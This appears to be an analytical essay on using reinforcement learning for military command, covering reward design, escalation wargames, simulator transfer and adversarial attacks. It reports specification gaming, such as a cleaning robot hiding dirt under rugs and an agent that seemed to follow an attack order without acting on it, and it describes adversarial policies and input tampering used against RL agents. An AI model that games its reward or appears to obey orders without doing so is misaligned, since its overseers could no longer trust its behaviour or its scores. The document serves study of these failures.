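Let the potential Φ be minus the distance to the enemy in kilometres, with a discount factor γ = 0.99. Moving from 3 kilometres to 2 earns a bonus of 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02. Moving back earns 0.99 × (−3) + 2 = −0.97, which cancels nearly all of it. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the battle, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. An agent that starts 3 kilometres away therefore gets 3 points by any route, and can't collect more by moving back and forth.

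Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this on agents that had to cross small mazes while seeing only the area around them. When the agents earned a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away, none of 20 runs learned the task, and the trained agents moved in loops. The safe formula did better, but its results depended heavily on the choice of potential. In a maze with a line of lava, using straight-line distance gave no clear benefit, and the share of early training episodes that ended in the lava rose from 23% to 53%. Using distance along the open path made learning faster. But when a wall replaced the lava and the agents had a narrower view, three of ten runs using path distance never learned the task.

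TigerClaw has a similar layout, since a straight line to Objective Lion may run into an impassable stretch of the wadi. A potential based on the route through the crossings would guide the agent better.

Even perfect shaping only helps an agent find the policy that scores highest under the original reward. If the stand-off scores 30 and the attack 20, adding 3 points to both still leaves the stand-off 10 points ahead.

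### Limits and separate scores

A *constraint* sets a limit on losses instead of a fixed penalty for them. The designer might ask for as many Red losses as possible while Blue loses no more than three units per battle on average. During training, the algorithm raises the penalty for Blue losses while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it when the agent stays within it. The designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance, and a commander can discuss a limit of three units more easily than a weight of −10. But a limit on the average can still allow disasters, since a force that loses no units in four battles and 15 in the fifth averages three.

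A constraint also covers only the failures its designer anticipated. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated cleaning robot to score well on a dirt sensor. The robot covered dirt with rugs and delivered none to the bin. Osei then penalized covering dirt and picking it up without delivering it, and added demonstrations of proper cleaning. The new robot used no rugs and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt. Both robots scored 23 on the sensor. Osei had built the gridworld and knew both exploits in advance, but a designer working with a full combat simulator would not know the exploits beforehand.

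An agent can also satisfy a constraint without obeying the order behind it. Researchers at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, the Dutch Faculty of Military Sciences and Tilburg University gave an agent 16 commands in a simple war game (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026, *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*). They required it to carry out each command successfully 80% of the time. OFFENSE reached 79%, which suggested that the agent was following the command. The researchers then issued OFFENSE or DEFENSE from the same kind of position. On a scale from the agent's own base (0) to the enemy's (1), its army stood at 0.463 under OFFENSE and 0.469 under DEFENSE, so the order to attack had not moved it forward. OFFENSE had still reached 79% because the agent had mostly received it in situations where its army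 would have advanced anyway. Some other commands did work. After HEAVY, for example, every new combat unit was heavy.

Leenders and colleagues recommend measuring obedience by this kind of comparison. Military developers could easily copy the test by giving an agent two different orders in the same situation and checking whether its actions change.

*Multi-objective* methods keep the scores separate. The attack would appear as "crossed, 5 destroyed, 4 lost" and the stand-off as "not crossed, 4 destroyed, 1 lost". Neither is better on every measure, so the software can't rank them without a further rule, but a commander who sees both can choose. The person responsible for the mission then decides how to weigh the measures, instead of a programmer. This gets unwieldy with ten measures instead of three, and training still needs either a way to combine them or a separate policy for each combination.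 These methods also can't account for anything that nobody measured, so if no measure records whether Blue holds Objective Lion, no choice of weights will make the agent take it.

### Learning the reward from people's choices

Officers who can't put a number on a crossing can usually say which of two battles went better. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) turned such judgements into a reward. People compare pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, and a neural network learns to give the preferred clips higher scores. A common formula for the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

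P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the clips' total learned rewards. Equal totals give a 50% chance, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. An officer who chose the attack over the stand-off, and the wait over the rush, would push the learned reward towards the right order in both pairs. With enough examples the network might even pick up that a crossing counts only if Blue can hold it, provided that its input shows how strong Blue still is.

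However, according to *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the comparisons determine only the relative order of the clips, so many different step-by-step rewards can fit the same answers. These rewards may give different scores to battles unlike any the officers saw, and an agent that searches hard for a high score is likely to end up in such a battle.

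In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) used software to search for simulated robot actions that scored well under a learned reward. Searching harder cut the robots' true performance by up to 76%, even though the learned reward still matched 75% to 97% of the comparisons held back from its training. In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer, and the reward was learned from 300 human comparisons. The arm succeeded in all 20 runs with the weakest search and in none of 20 with harder search. A policy that copied demonstrations opened the drawer every time.

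Bakshi and Bose studied a planner that runs a new search at every step, not a trained RL policy. But *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found a similar pattern in RL. More capable agents tended to score higher on a flawed reward and lower on the true objective, sometimes with a sudden drop. An agent's good behaviour after a day of training is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave after a week.

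Using 2,000 computer-generated comparison labels instead of 500 made hard search safe on the drawer task, but it still failed badly at sliding a plate. Of the remedies Bakshi and Bose tried, labelling the planner's own behaviour helped most. For a military agent, this would mean repeatedly bringing officers back to judge the battles it had most recently learned to fight. The officers would need to see enough of each battle to tell whether Blue could hold the far bank, and their answers would cover only the assigned mission, not whether it still served the war.

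## From winning a battle to serving a strategy

Suppose the officers' answers have led to a reward that matches the agent's mission and a simulator without flaws, and Blue now takes any objective headquarters names with losses the commander would accept. Taking that objective may still not help win the war, and hardly anything in the training of current agents addresses whether it does.

### One bridge, followed upwards

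In an invented example, Blue has to destroy a Red force in a river town by nightfall. The agent orders artillery to bring down the road bridge east of the town, which strands Red's reserve tanks on the far bank, and Blue wins with light losses. Two days later the division needs that bridge for its own advance and waits 36 hours while engineers build another. The bridge also carried the water main for 20,000 people and the only road to their hospital. Within a week a neighbouring ally, alarmed by the damage and the refugees at its border, bars Blue's aircraft from two of its airfields.

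| Effect of destroying the bridge | Level | When it appears | Does a battle simulator contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red's reserve cannot reach the town | Tactical | Within the hour | Yes, if bridges can fall |
| The division's advance stalls | Operational | Two days later | No, the rollout ended with the battle |
| Civilians lose water and a hospital | Strategic, and a legal matter | From the first hour | Not if the town has no inhabitants |
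| An ally closes two airfields | Strategic | Within a week | No, there are no governments in it |

A staff might well spot the three later effects during mission analysis, but the agent lacks the information to detect them. None of the 17 features that the Army Research Laboratory's OpSim agent received describes a civilian, an ally or the next battle.

Planners at the operational level commonly analyse their environment under six headings: political, military, economic, social, information and infrastructure. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, uses this list to explain why their work differs from a tactical commander's. A battle simulator models the military factors in detail and some infrastructure, such as roads and rivers, but omits most of the rest. Hochfellner also describes a purely military version of the bridge problem, in which reinforcing one line of operations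 may bring success there but cause another to "culminate" too early, meaning that it runs out of strength to continue.

Simulating a whole campaign does not remove the difficulty. CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) describes 24 runs of a wargame in which China invades Taiwan. In most of the games the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing, but they lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of people. CSIS judged that such losses would damage America's global position for many years, and concluded that "victory is therefore not enough." An agent rewarded only for keeping Taiwan autonomous would have earned full reward in most of those games.

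### Why more training would not help

A policy can only respond to what it observes. Imagine two wars that contain exactly the same battle for the river town. In one, the ally does not care about the bridge, and in the other it will close its airfields. Inside the simulator these are a single situation, so the policy has to treat them alike. In symbols, if two situations s₁ and s₂ produce the same observations o, then

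π(a | o(s₁)) = π(a | o(s₂)) for every action a

Even a million more rollouts would not change this, because the simulation does not include the ally. Training can at best find the action that does well in the battle.

The aims of a war also change during it. A government may want an invading army destroyed in June but, with talks about to open in September, prefer to contain it and keep the towns standing. Each change calls for a new reward function and another training run. Designers could instead train one policy to follow several aims and let a commander switch between them, much as the Dutch researchers did with their 16 commands, but this covers only the aims somebody listed beforehand.

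Data on the strategic effects of battles are also scarce. The OpSim agent learned from 482,000 battles, but there have been nowhere near that many comparable wars from which to learn how allies react to destroyed bridges. Records are thin even for narrower problems. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the U.S. Air Force, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) found only dozens of historical cases for the recovery of isolated personnel, such as a pilot shot down behind enemy lines. They also note that models based on physics are more mature than models of how an adversary behaves. A simulator can therefore estimate how many shells it takes to destroy a bridge far better than how a government will react.

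Suppose an engineer makes the effort anyway, adds the ally to the simulator, and sets a penalty of 10,000 points for losing the airfields. Discounting may still wipe it out. With γ = 0.99, the setting that AGAMOTTO used, a reward 1,000 decisions away keeps this share of its value:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

A thousand decisions ahead, the 10,000 points shrink to about 0.43, less than the half point the OpSim agent earned for damaging one enemy unit. An agent that gives one order a minute makes a thousand decisions in under 17 hours, so a disaster the next morning would count for about 0.43 points in its current decision.

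| Discount factor γ | Share left after 1,000 decisions (about 17 hours) | Share left after 43,200 decisions (30 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | Practically zero |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | Practically zero |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.013 |
| 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.65 |

Discounting is the easiest of the four problems to fix. The designer can raise γ, but this makes training noisier because thousands of later events then affect the return for each order. The designer can also have the agent decide less often. An agent that makes one decision a day reaches the end of the month in 30 decisions, so with γ = 0.99 a reward at that point keeps about 74% of its weight (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74).

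But raising γ only changes how heavily the agent weights rewards that somebody has put in. The return is the sum of γᵏ · rₖ, so if the simulator has no ally, the ally contributes zero to every rₖ and therefore to the return, at any γ. Raising γ doesn't account for the stalled advance either, because the rollout stops at nightfall and produces no rewards after that.

A designer can fix this problem by adding a final reward, such as −40 if the bridge is down when the battle ends. The agent would then search for another way to stop the tanks. This is strategic mapping done by hand, because a person had to work out that the division would need the bridge and turn that conclusion into a number. Someone has to repeat the work for the next bridge, which the division may want destroyed.

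### Ten games and ten command processes

Walsh and colleagues tried to measure how much games differ from real C2. They compared ten games and AI test problems, from tic-tac-toe to StarCraft II, with ten C2 processes, from planning a Tomahawk missile strike to retargeting nuclear weapons. They scored each on ten characteristics that make a problem hard, from 0 (absent) to 4 (present to a large extent). For example, a process scored 0 for operational tempo if responses could take weeks, 2 if they had to come within hours, and 4 if within seconds.

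They found 30% of the characteristics present in the games and 93% in the C2 processes. The median game had 2.5 of the ten, and the median C2 process had 9. The rows for StarCraft II and for the Army's military decision-making process look like this:

| Characteristic (a higher score means harder) | StarCraft II | Army planning process |
|---|---|---|
| Operational tempo: how quickly decisions must come | 4 | 1 |
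| Environment change: how soon past learning goes out of date | 0 | 3 |
| Complexity: the number of possible states and actions | 2 | 2 |
| Low reducibility: how hard it is to split into separate parts | 3 | 3 |
| Scarcity of data | 0 | 3 |
| Clutter and noise | 1 | 3 |
| Chance in the results of actions | 0 | 1 |
| Unclear goals | 0 | 2 |
| Incomplete information | 2 | 2 |
| Operational risks and benefits | 0 | 3 |

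StarCraft and war match on complexity, reducibility and incomplete information, and StarCraft is harder on tempo. People who say that StarCraft resembles war mostly have these features in mind, and on these features the comparison is reasonable. War differs in its scarce data, changing context, higher stakes and goals that nobody has fully defined. Most of these differences also weaken strategic mapping.

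The headline percentages should be read with care because any score above zero counted as "present", so a 1 counted as much as a 4. With a threshold of 2, the figures become 28% for games and 70% for C2 processes, a smaller but still large gap. Simple games such as Tetris also lower the figure for games; StarCraft II had five of the ten characteristics. Hardly any game could score on operational risks, because no lives are at stake in a game.

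Different people also scored the games and the C2 processes. Two members of the research team scored each game and settled their disagreements, while a single current or former officer scored each C2 process in an interview. Walsh and colleagues say they therefore could not check whether a second officer would have given similar scores. People may well find more complications in their own job than an outsider would.

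A rating exercise of this kind can show that success at StarCraft is weak evidence that an AI system would succeed at Army planning. Walsh and colleagues did not have an AI system attempt Army planning for these ratings, so the ratings cannot show that one would fail. A long list of difficulties also does not show which of them matters most.

When the researchers rebuilt TigerClaw inside StarCraft II, they reduced its goals to four scoring rules. Data were limited only by computing time, the aims never changed, and no one could get hurt. On the RAND scale, this moved the problem most of the way from the right-hand column to the left. That was a reasonable way to start, but the agent's score is weak evidence of how it would handle the difficulties they had removed.

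### The argument from judgement

Some scholars think the missing link is of a kind that machines cannot supply. The version that fits RL best comes from Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, who start from the economics of machine learning. A summary from Georgia Tech lists the four parts into which they divide a decision. At the river town, these would be:

- **data:** reports that Red's reserve tanks are moving
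- **prediction:** shelling the bridge would probably stop them
- **judgement:** whether stopping them is worth the bridge
- **action:** the order to fire

Machine learning makes prediction easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, and that both are often scarce in war. They expect greater reliance on AI to make people more important in war, and to cause friction and chronic controversy within the organisations that adopt it.

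An RL system contains a sort of judgement in its reward function. Its critic predicts outcomes, and the reward function sets their value. But a programmer chose those values months earlier, without knowing which bridge, ally or week of the war they would apply to. RL therefore seems to move judgement to an earlier time and a different person rather than remove it. A faster computer would not easily fix this problem.

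James Johnson's *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) puts more weight on the commander's mind. The OODA loop is U.S. Air Force colonel John Boyd's description of decision-making as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Armies often cite it as a reason to go through the cycle faster than the enemy, but Johnson thinks they have missed its central part, orientation. Boyd used the term for the whole background of culture, experience and unfolding circumstances through which a person makes sense of events, and which shapes even what that person notices. An officer who grew up near the river town might see a water supply where a newcomer sees only a crossing.

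Johnson connects this to "military genius", the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the talent that lets some commanders act well in confusion. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) also open *Artificial Intelligence in War* with Clausewitz, who denied that any model of the art of war could support a commander at all times. Johnson lists questions he thinks no algorithm can settle, such as when a state should sue for peace and which interests are worth soldiers' lives. He adds that a change in strategic objectives can make existing data useless or misleading.

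His account of the technology is less precise than his account of command. He describes AI as "linear" algorithms trained on static datasets, and classes StarCraft as a static environment with no feedback. But neural networks are not linear, an RL agent generates its own data as it plays, and a StarCraft opponent responds to what the agent does. His argument still holds if it is applied to the simulator, because the agent can adapt to anything that happens there, but the set of possible events is fixed.

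Hunter and Bowen (2024), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, make the most sweeping claim, that more data and computing power will not make AI much more useful in command, whether tactical or strategic. They argue that war calls for *abductive* reasoning, which finds the best explanation for a surprising fact, whereas machine learning is *inductive* and generalises from past examples, and that neither can replace the other.

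Suppose Blue's scouts reach a bridge that its defenders have recently left. Red may have fled or set a trap, or the two governments may have agreed a ceasefire that the brigade has not yet heard about. A good commander considers the possibility of a ceasefire and calls headquarters before crossing. An RL agent does whatever scored best in the most similar training states, and if no training battle ended in a ceasefire, crossing probably scored well.

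Hunter and Bowen seem right about policies like these, but their claim is too strong for every future system, and for tactical command in particular. A simulated battle has a limited number of explanations for an empty bridge, and a policy can learn to act sensibly in most of those cases without naming the explanation. Hunter and Bowen also argue from the nature of two kinds of logic, and they don't estimate how much worse a machine's decisions would be or how often. Their argument applies less to language models, which can at least state an explanation that nobody listed.

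### What the replies get right

Human strategists also misjudge things, sometimes catastrophically. Johnson concedes that mental shortcuts produce biases and blind spots, and calls human decisions in war far from perfect. The fair comparison for an RL agent is an ordinary headquarters working under difficult conditions, where the genius Clausewitz described is rare.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* retells a Cold War nuclear scare that has evidence for both sides. Soviet intelligence saw American preparations with dummy warheads and could not tell that they were fake, so Soviet leaders readied real ones, which the Americans then saw. People had created the danger by misreading each other, but Leonard Perroots, a U.S. Air Force general, defused it. He correctly guessed what the Soviets must have thought and advised his superiors not to respond in kind. Brookings suggests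 that AI might have chosen war in such a crisis, which is speculation. The episode does show that Perroots helped by explaining Soviet behaviour, and an agent trained in a battle simulator would have had no reason to look for an explanation.

A better reply is that most command decisions are not strategic. In a battle of 600 orders, perhaps 590 concern which company moves first, where to refuel, and which gun covers which road. Walsh and colleagues recommend starting with C2 processes that have fewer of the ten characteristics, or giving AI only the suitable parts of larger ones. Johnson objects that tactical decisions "invariably have strategic effects", so confining AI to the tactical level would do little to contain them. "Invariably" is an overstatement, since where a company refuels does not matter to allies. The main difficulty is that nothing marks the other ten orders as strategic.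 Armies already deal with part of this through rules of engagement and lists of places that nobody may strike without permission. A programmer can block the same actions for an agent, but this would protect the river bridge only if someone had already put it on the list.

Richer models could also narrow the gap, more for some effects than for others. A laboratory could capture the stalled advance by also simulating the division's next battle, using tools it already has. It could add the town's inhabitants, and even a rough count of people without water would be better than none. The ally is much harder to model, because anyone who adds political models for RL, as DARPA's COMPOEX program did for human planners, will have to guess how strongly each event affects each government. A human planner can doubt such a guess, but an agent in training would search for whatever plan looks best if the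 guess is true, much as it exploits errors in a reward.

Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, rejects this whole argument. He expects AI to control military operations entirely, at least in the decisive early engagements of wars after 2030, and he expects any military that keeps humans in the loop to lose. His forecast depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people at every cognitive task, so it is not an argument for today's RL agents. He cites the Maven targeting system as a sign of what is coming and credits it with enabling more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, but the count does not show what the strikes achieved politically. Lacey still concludes that officers will need to understand war more deeply than ever, which is close to Goldfarb and Lindsay's view.

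Others who favour AI in higher command are less confident that people could understand its plans. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that advanced AI should shape decisions at the operational level, but warns that commanders may end up carrying out "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible strategies". That would be a serious defect even in a brilliant plan, because an officer who cannot understand a plan cannot tell whether it still serves the purpose of the war. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* reports that RAND researchers expect mission command to remain desirable as AI spreads. Mission command depends on subordinates who understand the war's purpose.

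### How sound moves add up to a crisis

Weak strategic mapping is most dangerous before a war has properly started. Imagine that Blue and Red warships face each other within missile range during a dispute over an island. Whichever side fires first destroys six enemy ships and loses two. An agent that counts ships destroyed minus ships lost therefore gets +4 for firing first, −4 if the enemy does, and 0 if everyone holds fire. Let p be the chance that the enemy will fire if Blue waits. Then

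- firing now is worth +4
- waiting is worth −4p

The agent does better by firing for every value of p, including zero. The same is true for Red, so two well-trained agents start a war that neither government wants.

If any exchange of missiles also carries a 100-point penalty, to represent the war that would follow, firing is worth 4 − 100 = −96 and waiting is worth −104p. Waiting is now better unless the enemy is more than 92% likely to fire. The decision reversed because of the penalty, which had to come from outside the battle.

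Speed makes a missing number of this kind harder to correct. Suppose the two governments need three hours to meet and exchange messages before anyone can call a halt. In that time, three moves happen if each side takes an hour to answer the other's last move, and 180 happen if each answer takes a minute. Boyd warned, in a passage that Johnson quotes, that the fast rhythm of lower levels must fit within the slower rhythm of higher ones. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions the feared result, "flash war", among the risks that analysts associate with military AI.

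The moves need not be attacks. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* gives the example of uncrewed boats sent out to deceive an enemy. This may be a clever trick in a battle, but it could be destabilising in a crowded, heavily armed area such as the South China Sea.

RAND explored the problem with a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In its future scenario China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all of them had AI and autonomous weapons. An article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, retells the game move by move:

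1. The United States launched a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier to cut it off from China's AI decision-support system, with limited effect. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to fully autonomous. China only watched.
2. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans were baffled and saw no point in it, and the blockade failed.
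3. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship went down.
4. Japan and the United States sent out anti-submarine forces. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
5. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which took losses and withdrew. China declared victory, and the Americans said they would have considered attacking its carriers next.

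Each step had a reason. Sinking an uncrewed ship looks like a low-risk way to apply pressure, and shooting down a drone looks even less risky. The game's lead author, Yuna Wong, recalls in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first human deaths changed the course of the game, and that the machines had escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage.

RAND lists the speed of autonomous systems as a cause of inadvertent escalation in the game. In the Sasakawa account, the role of speed is hard to identify. The turning points have more to do with misunderstanding, as with the lone destroyer, and with how little anyone minded attacking machines. Both could happen in a slow-moving crisis. Speed probably made them worse by leaving less time to consider what the other side meant, and RAND expects machines to be worse than people at reading the other side's signals, especially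 attempts to de-escalate.

This was one game about imagined future weapons, and it did not test a trained RL agent. It can show one way a crisis could grow, but not how likely that is. The Sasakawa article notes that wargames depend on who plays them. Another game suggests that caution is not always safer. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), China invaded Taiwan when it faced a cautious AI-led council and backed down against a more aggressive human one.

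RAND also judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, as was largely the case for Japan and the United States. It judged escalation most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire, which was closer to China's position. The safer arrangement, however, left the initiative with China.

In RAND's game, a compromise that let agents act at full speed but required human approval before any attack on people would have allowed both the sinking of the cargo ship and the shooting down of the aircraft.

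## When the enemy or the ground differs from the simulation

The Army Research Laboratory both trained and tested its agents on TigerClaw. RL researchers typically test a policy only on the problem it was trained on, according to *The MAL Simulator* (2026), a paper on simulated cyber operations. A brigade, however, would use the policy at a river that was not in the simulation, against an enemy that makes its own plans.

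Suppose a policy has learned to send its tanks across a river by the northern ford, which worked in nearly every training battle. The real river may have no northern ford, which the simulator could have represented but never did. The ford may exist but have a softer bed than the simulator assumed, so the tanks sink. Or the simulator may have the terrain right, but Red has noticed that Blue always goes north and has mined the ford.

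These failures need different remedies. More varied training would help with the missing ford, but not with the soft riverbed if every simulated river contains the same error. In that case, further practice would only make the policy more likely to choose the ford. To learn about the mines, the agent needs a training opponent that changes its plan when Blue becomes predictable.

### One policy, five aircraft

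*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) tested how well a policy performs when the aircraft changes. In its simulated long-range air combat, the policy chooses heading, altitude, speed and when to fire, and a separate controller for each type of aircraft does the flying. A policy trained only on the F-16 won 52.8% of its fights in that aircraft, 32.5% in an F-4N and 22.0% in an F/A-18. It won 80.1% in an F-22, presumably because the F-22 is a better aircraft, so a high win rate in a new aircraft doesn't show that the policy suits it.

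Sun and Tan also trained a policy on all five aircraft in the study. It won 55.3% of the time on average, compared with 47.0% for the F-16 policy. Even in the F-16, it won 65.9% of the time, more than the F-16 policy did. These figures come from a single run, so luck may account for some of the gain. The test was also fairly easy, because the hand-built controllers compensated for much of the difference between the aircraft. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023), from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, says that most agents trained for air combat will fail in environments slightly different from the one they learned in.

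Training on several aircraft is a simple case of randomised training conditions. For each rollout, the program draws the terrain, the forces, the weapon ranges and perhaps the delay in reports from ranges set by a person. Memorising one river brings the policy little reward, so training favours orders that work at many rivers. This protects the policy only against conditions roughly within the chosen ranges. Randomisation can also make the policy worse at particular problems, since, as *The MAL Simulator* notes, the policy that does best over a wide range of problems need not be the best for each of them.

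### When the simulator is wrong

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an interceptor whose policy was trained on 40 to 50 position updates a second but received only 10 to 20 in early flights. When the interceptor missed, the researchers could not tell whether the policy or the target tracking was at fault, so they replaced the real target with a virtual one. The policy could intercept the virtual target, which suggested that it had transferred from simulation reasonably well.

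The flights also put the interceptor in a situation it had not been trained for. In the simulator, an engagement ended when the interceptor reached the target. In flight, the aircraft kept going after it passed through the virtual target, then turned violently to find it again. A battle policy whose training rollouts end when Blue takes the town would be just as unprepared for a counter-attack.

When AI agents flew a modified F-16, DARPA (2023) reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". According to DefenseScoop, it did not disclose what they were. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots were on board throughout and never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. This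 is encouraging for aircraft control, but a command simulator also has to represent tired soldiers, late reports and enemy decisions, which are much harder to model than flight.

### Letting the agent fight itself

A scripted Red teaches Blue to beat that script. In *self-play*, the opponent is the learning agent itself. One network gives orders to both sides, the algorithm makes the winning side's orders more likely and the losing side's less likely, and the updated network then plays both sides again. The opponent therefore improves as fast as the agent does. (TigerClaw's two forces differ, so a laboratory would probably train a separate Red policy alongside Blue's.)

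This protects against a weakness that the current opponent can find, but it can also go round in circles. Imagine that Blue must choose between a northern and a southern crossing, and Red can guard only one. Blue succeeds 80% of the time at an unguarded crossing and 20% at a guarded one. If Blue always goes north, Red learns to guard the north, Blue switches to the south, Red follows, and neither side ends up any wiser. Blue's safest policy is to choose at random. If p is the chance that Blue goes north, its chance of success is

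- 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) if Red guards the north
- 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) if Red guards the south

At p = 0.5 both equal 50%, so Red gains nothing by studying Blue. If Blue always goes north and Red knows it, Blue succeeds only 20% of the time. The difference of 30 percentage points is the always-north policy's *exploitability*, meaning how much more the best possible opponent gains against it than against perfect play.

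Training against a *population* of opponents makes such circles less likely. The program keeps older versions of Red, some guarding the north and some the south, and Blue has to do well against all of them. DeepMind's AlphaStar added "exploiters" to its league of opponents, which were agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. Varied opponents protect against forgetting old threats and against some odd tactics that ordinary self-play never produces, but each extra opponent adds training time.

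It has become less clear whether population training is necessary. It helped the agent in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) beat a wider variety of styles in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only the area near their own territory. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) dropped the population and got a much stronger agent after seven days of training on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. But they deployed a running average of the network's recent versions, partly because they expected it to retain habits that worked against opponents the newest version no longer met.

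Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, is a good test of a program against an opponent looking for weaknesses. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, controlled the circling by matching the size of each update to the strength of a term that keeps the policy from changing erratically. Their program then played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. They told him the program would not adapt to him, and paid him extra for each win or draw. He won one game, drew four and lost 15.

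Hidden information and an adaptive human opponent are therefore no longer enough to defeat RL. But Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems with "fast, accurate simulators", and both games have one. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 real games in their simulator, and every square of the board matched on every turn. An army cannot check a simulated war that way. Self-play also limits Red to the moves that the simulator allows, so Red will never use a new type of drone unless someone has programmed it.

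### A superhuman program with a hole in it

KataGo, an open-source Go program trained by self-play, was already far stronger than any human when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of it. Training this adversary took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

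Amateurs could beat the adversary at Go, but it defeated KataGo by luring the program into a ring-shaped formation whose danger KataGo detected too late. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs. Wang and colleagues found this trick only after they had blocked a different one used by an earlier adversary.

KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new adversaries against each defended program.

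| Defence | Result against earlier adversaries | Result against new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from known attacks | Never lost to the original adversary | Lost up to 92% of games |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few percent of games | Lost 81% to one adversary, and 42% to another even when searching very deeply |
| A different type of neural network | Lost 2.5% to the original adversary | Lost 78% |

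Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. A beginner can learn to avoid them all from one explanation, but the program seems to have learned each variation separately. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that plays only against itself may never explore the positions where its strategy fails. They consider training against a population of opponents a promising alternative, but did not test it. They also found that defending against a fixed attack is easy, so a developer can truthfully report that a program beats every known attack even though a new one would easily defeat it.

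The comparison with war is imperfect because the attackers could play against a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, while an enemy army gets few battles and no restarts. To practice the same way, the army would have to steal the policy or build a close imitation, which is a good reason to guard a trained policy as carefully as a war plan. Secrecy may not be enough, though, since people could use the ring trick against more than one Go program.

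An enemy can also take options away, for instance by destroying a crossing. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested this on self-play agents in small games, mostly simplified poker. In the largest poker variant, an adversary that chose which options to remove had 4.8 times the effect of random removal, and the agents did not recover with further training.

### Reports that the enemy has altered

The Go adversary made only legal moves, but in war Red may also tamper with what Blue's agent sees. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, by researchers at Purdue University and the Army Research Laboratory, tested such tampering in two StarCraft II scenarios. Blue attacked in TigerClaw and defended Fort Irwin in the other, which was set around the National Training Center.

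The researchers trained agents with two algorithms, A3C for roughly 376,000 battles and proximal policy optimization (PPO) for roughly 134,000. They then made small changes to the map image and to a list of 287 numbers about the units and the game, choosing the changes most likely to mislead the network. Red's troops kept to a fixed script, so any fall in Blue's score came from these changes.

In most cases, the median reward over 100 battles fell steeply even when the changes were tiny. In TigerClaw, the PPO agent sent troops to parts of the map with no enemy in them, or had them move back and forth around one spot. Its aircraft, which were crucial to winning, finished with an average of 2% of their health, while Red's kept 77%. At Fort Irwin, Blue retreated to the bottom of the map and hardly fought, so Red survived. Blue lost only slightly more units than usual, so its casualties alone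 would not have revealed the failure.

Altering the map did most of the damage.

The attack barely affected one agent, the A3C agent in TigerClaw, but that agent was a much weaker player to begin with. When the researchers stopped a PPO agent's training early, at about the same level, it was similarly robust. Both agents seem to have been robust because they gave much the same orders regardless of their observations. Developers should therefore report an agent's normal score together with its score under attack.

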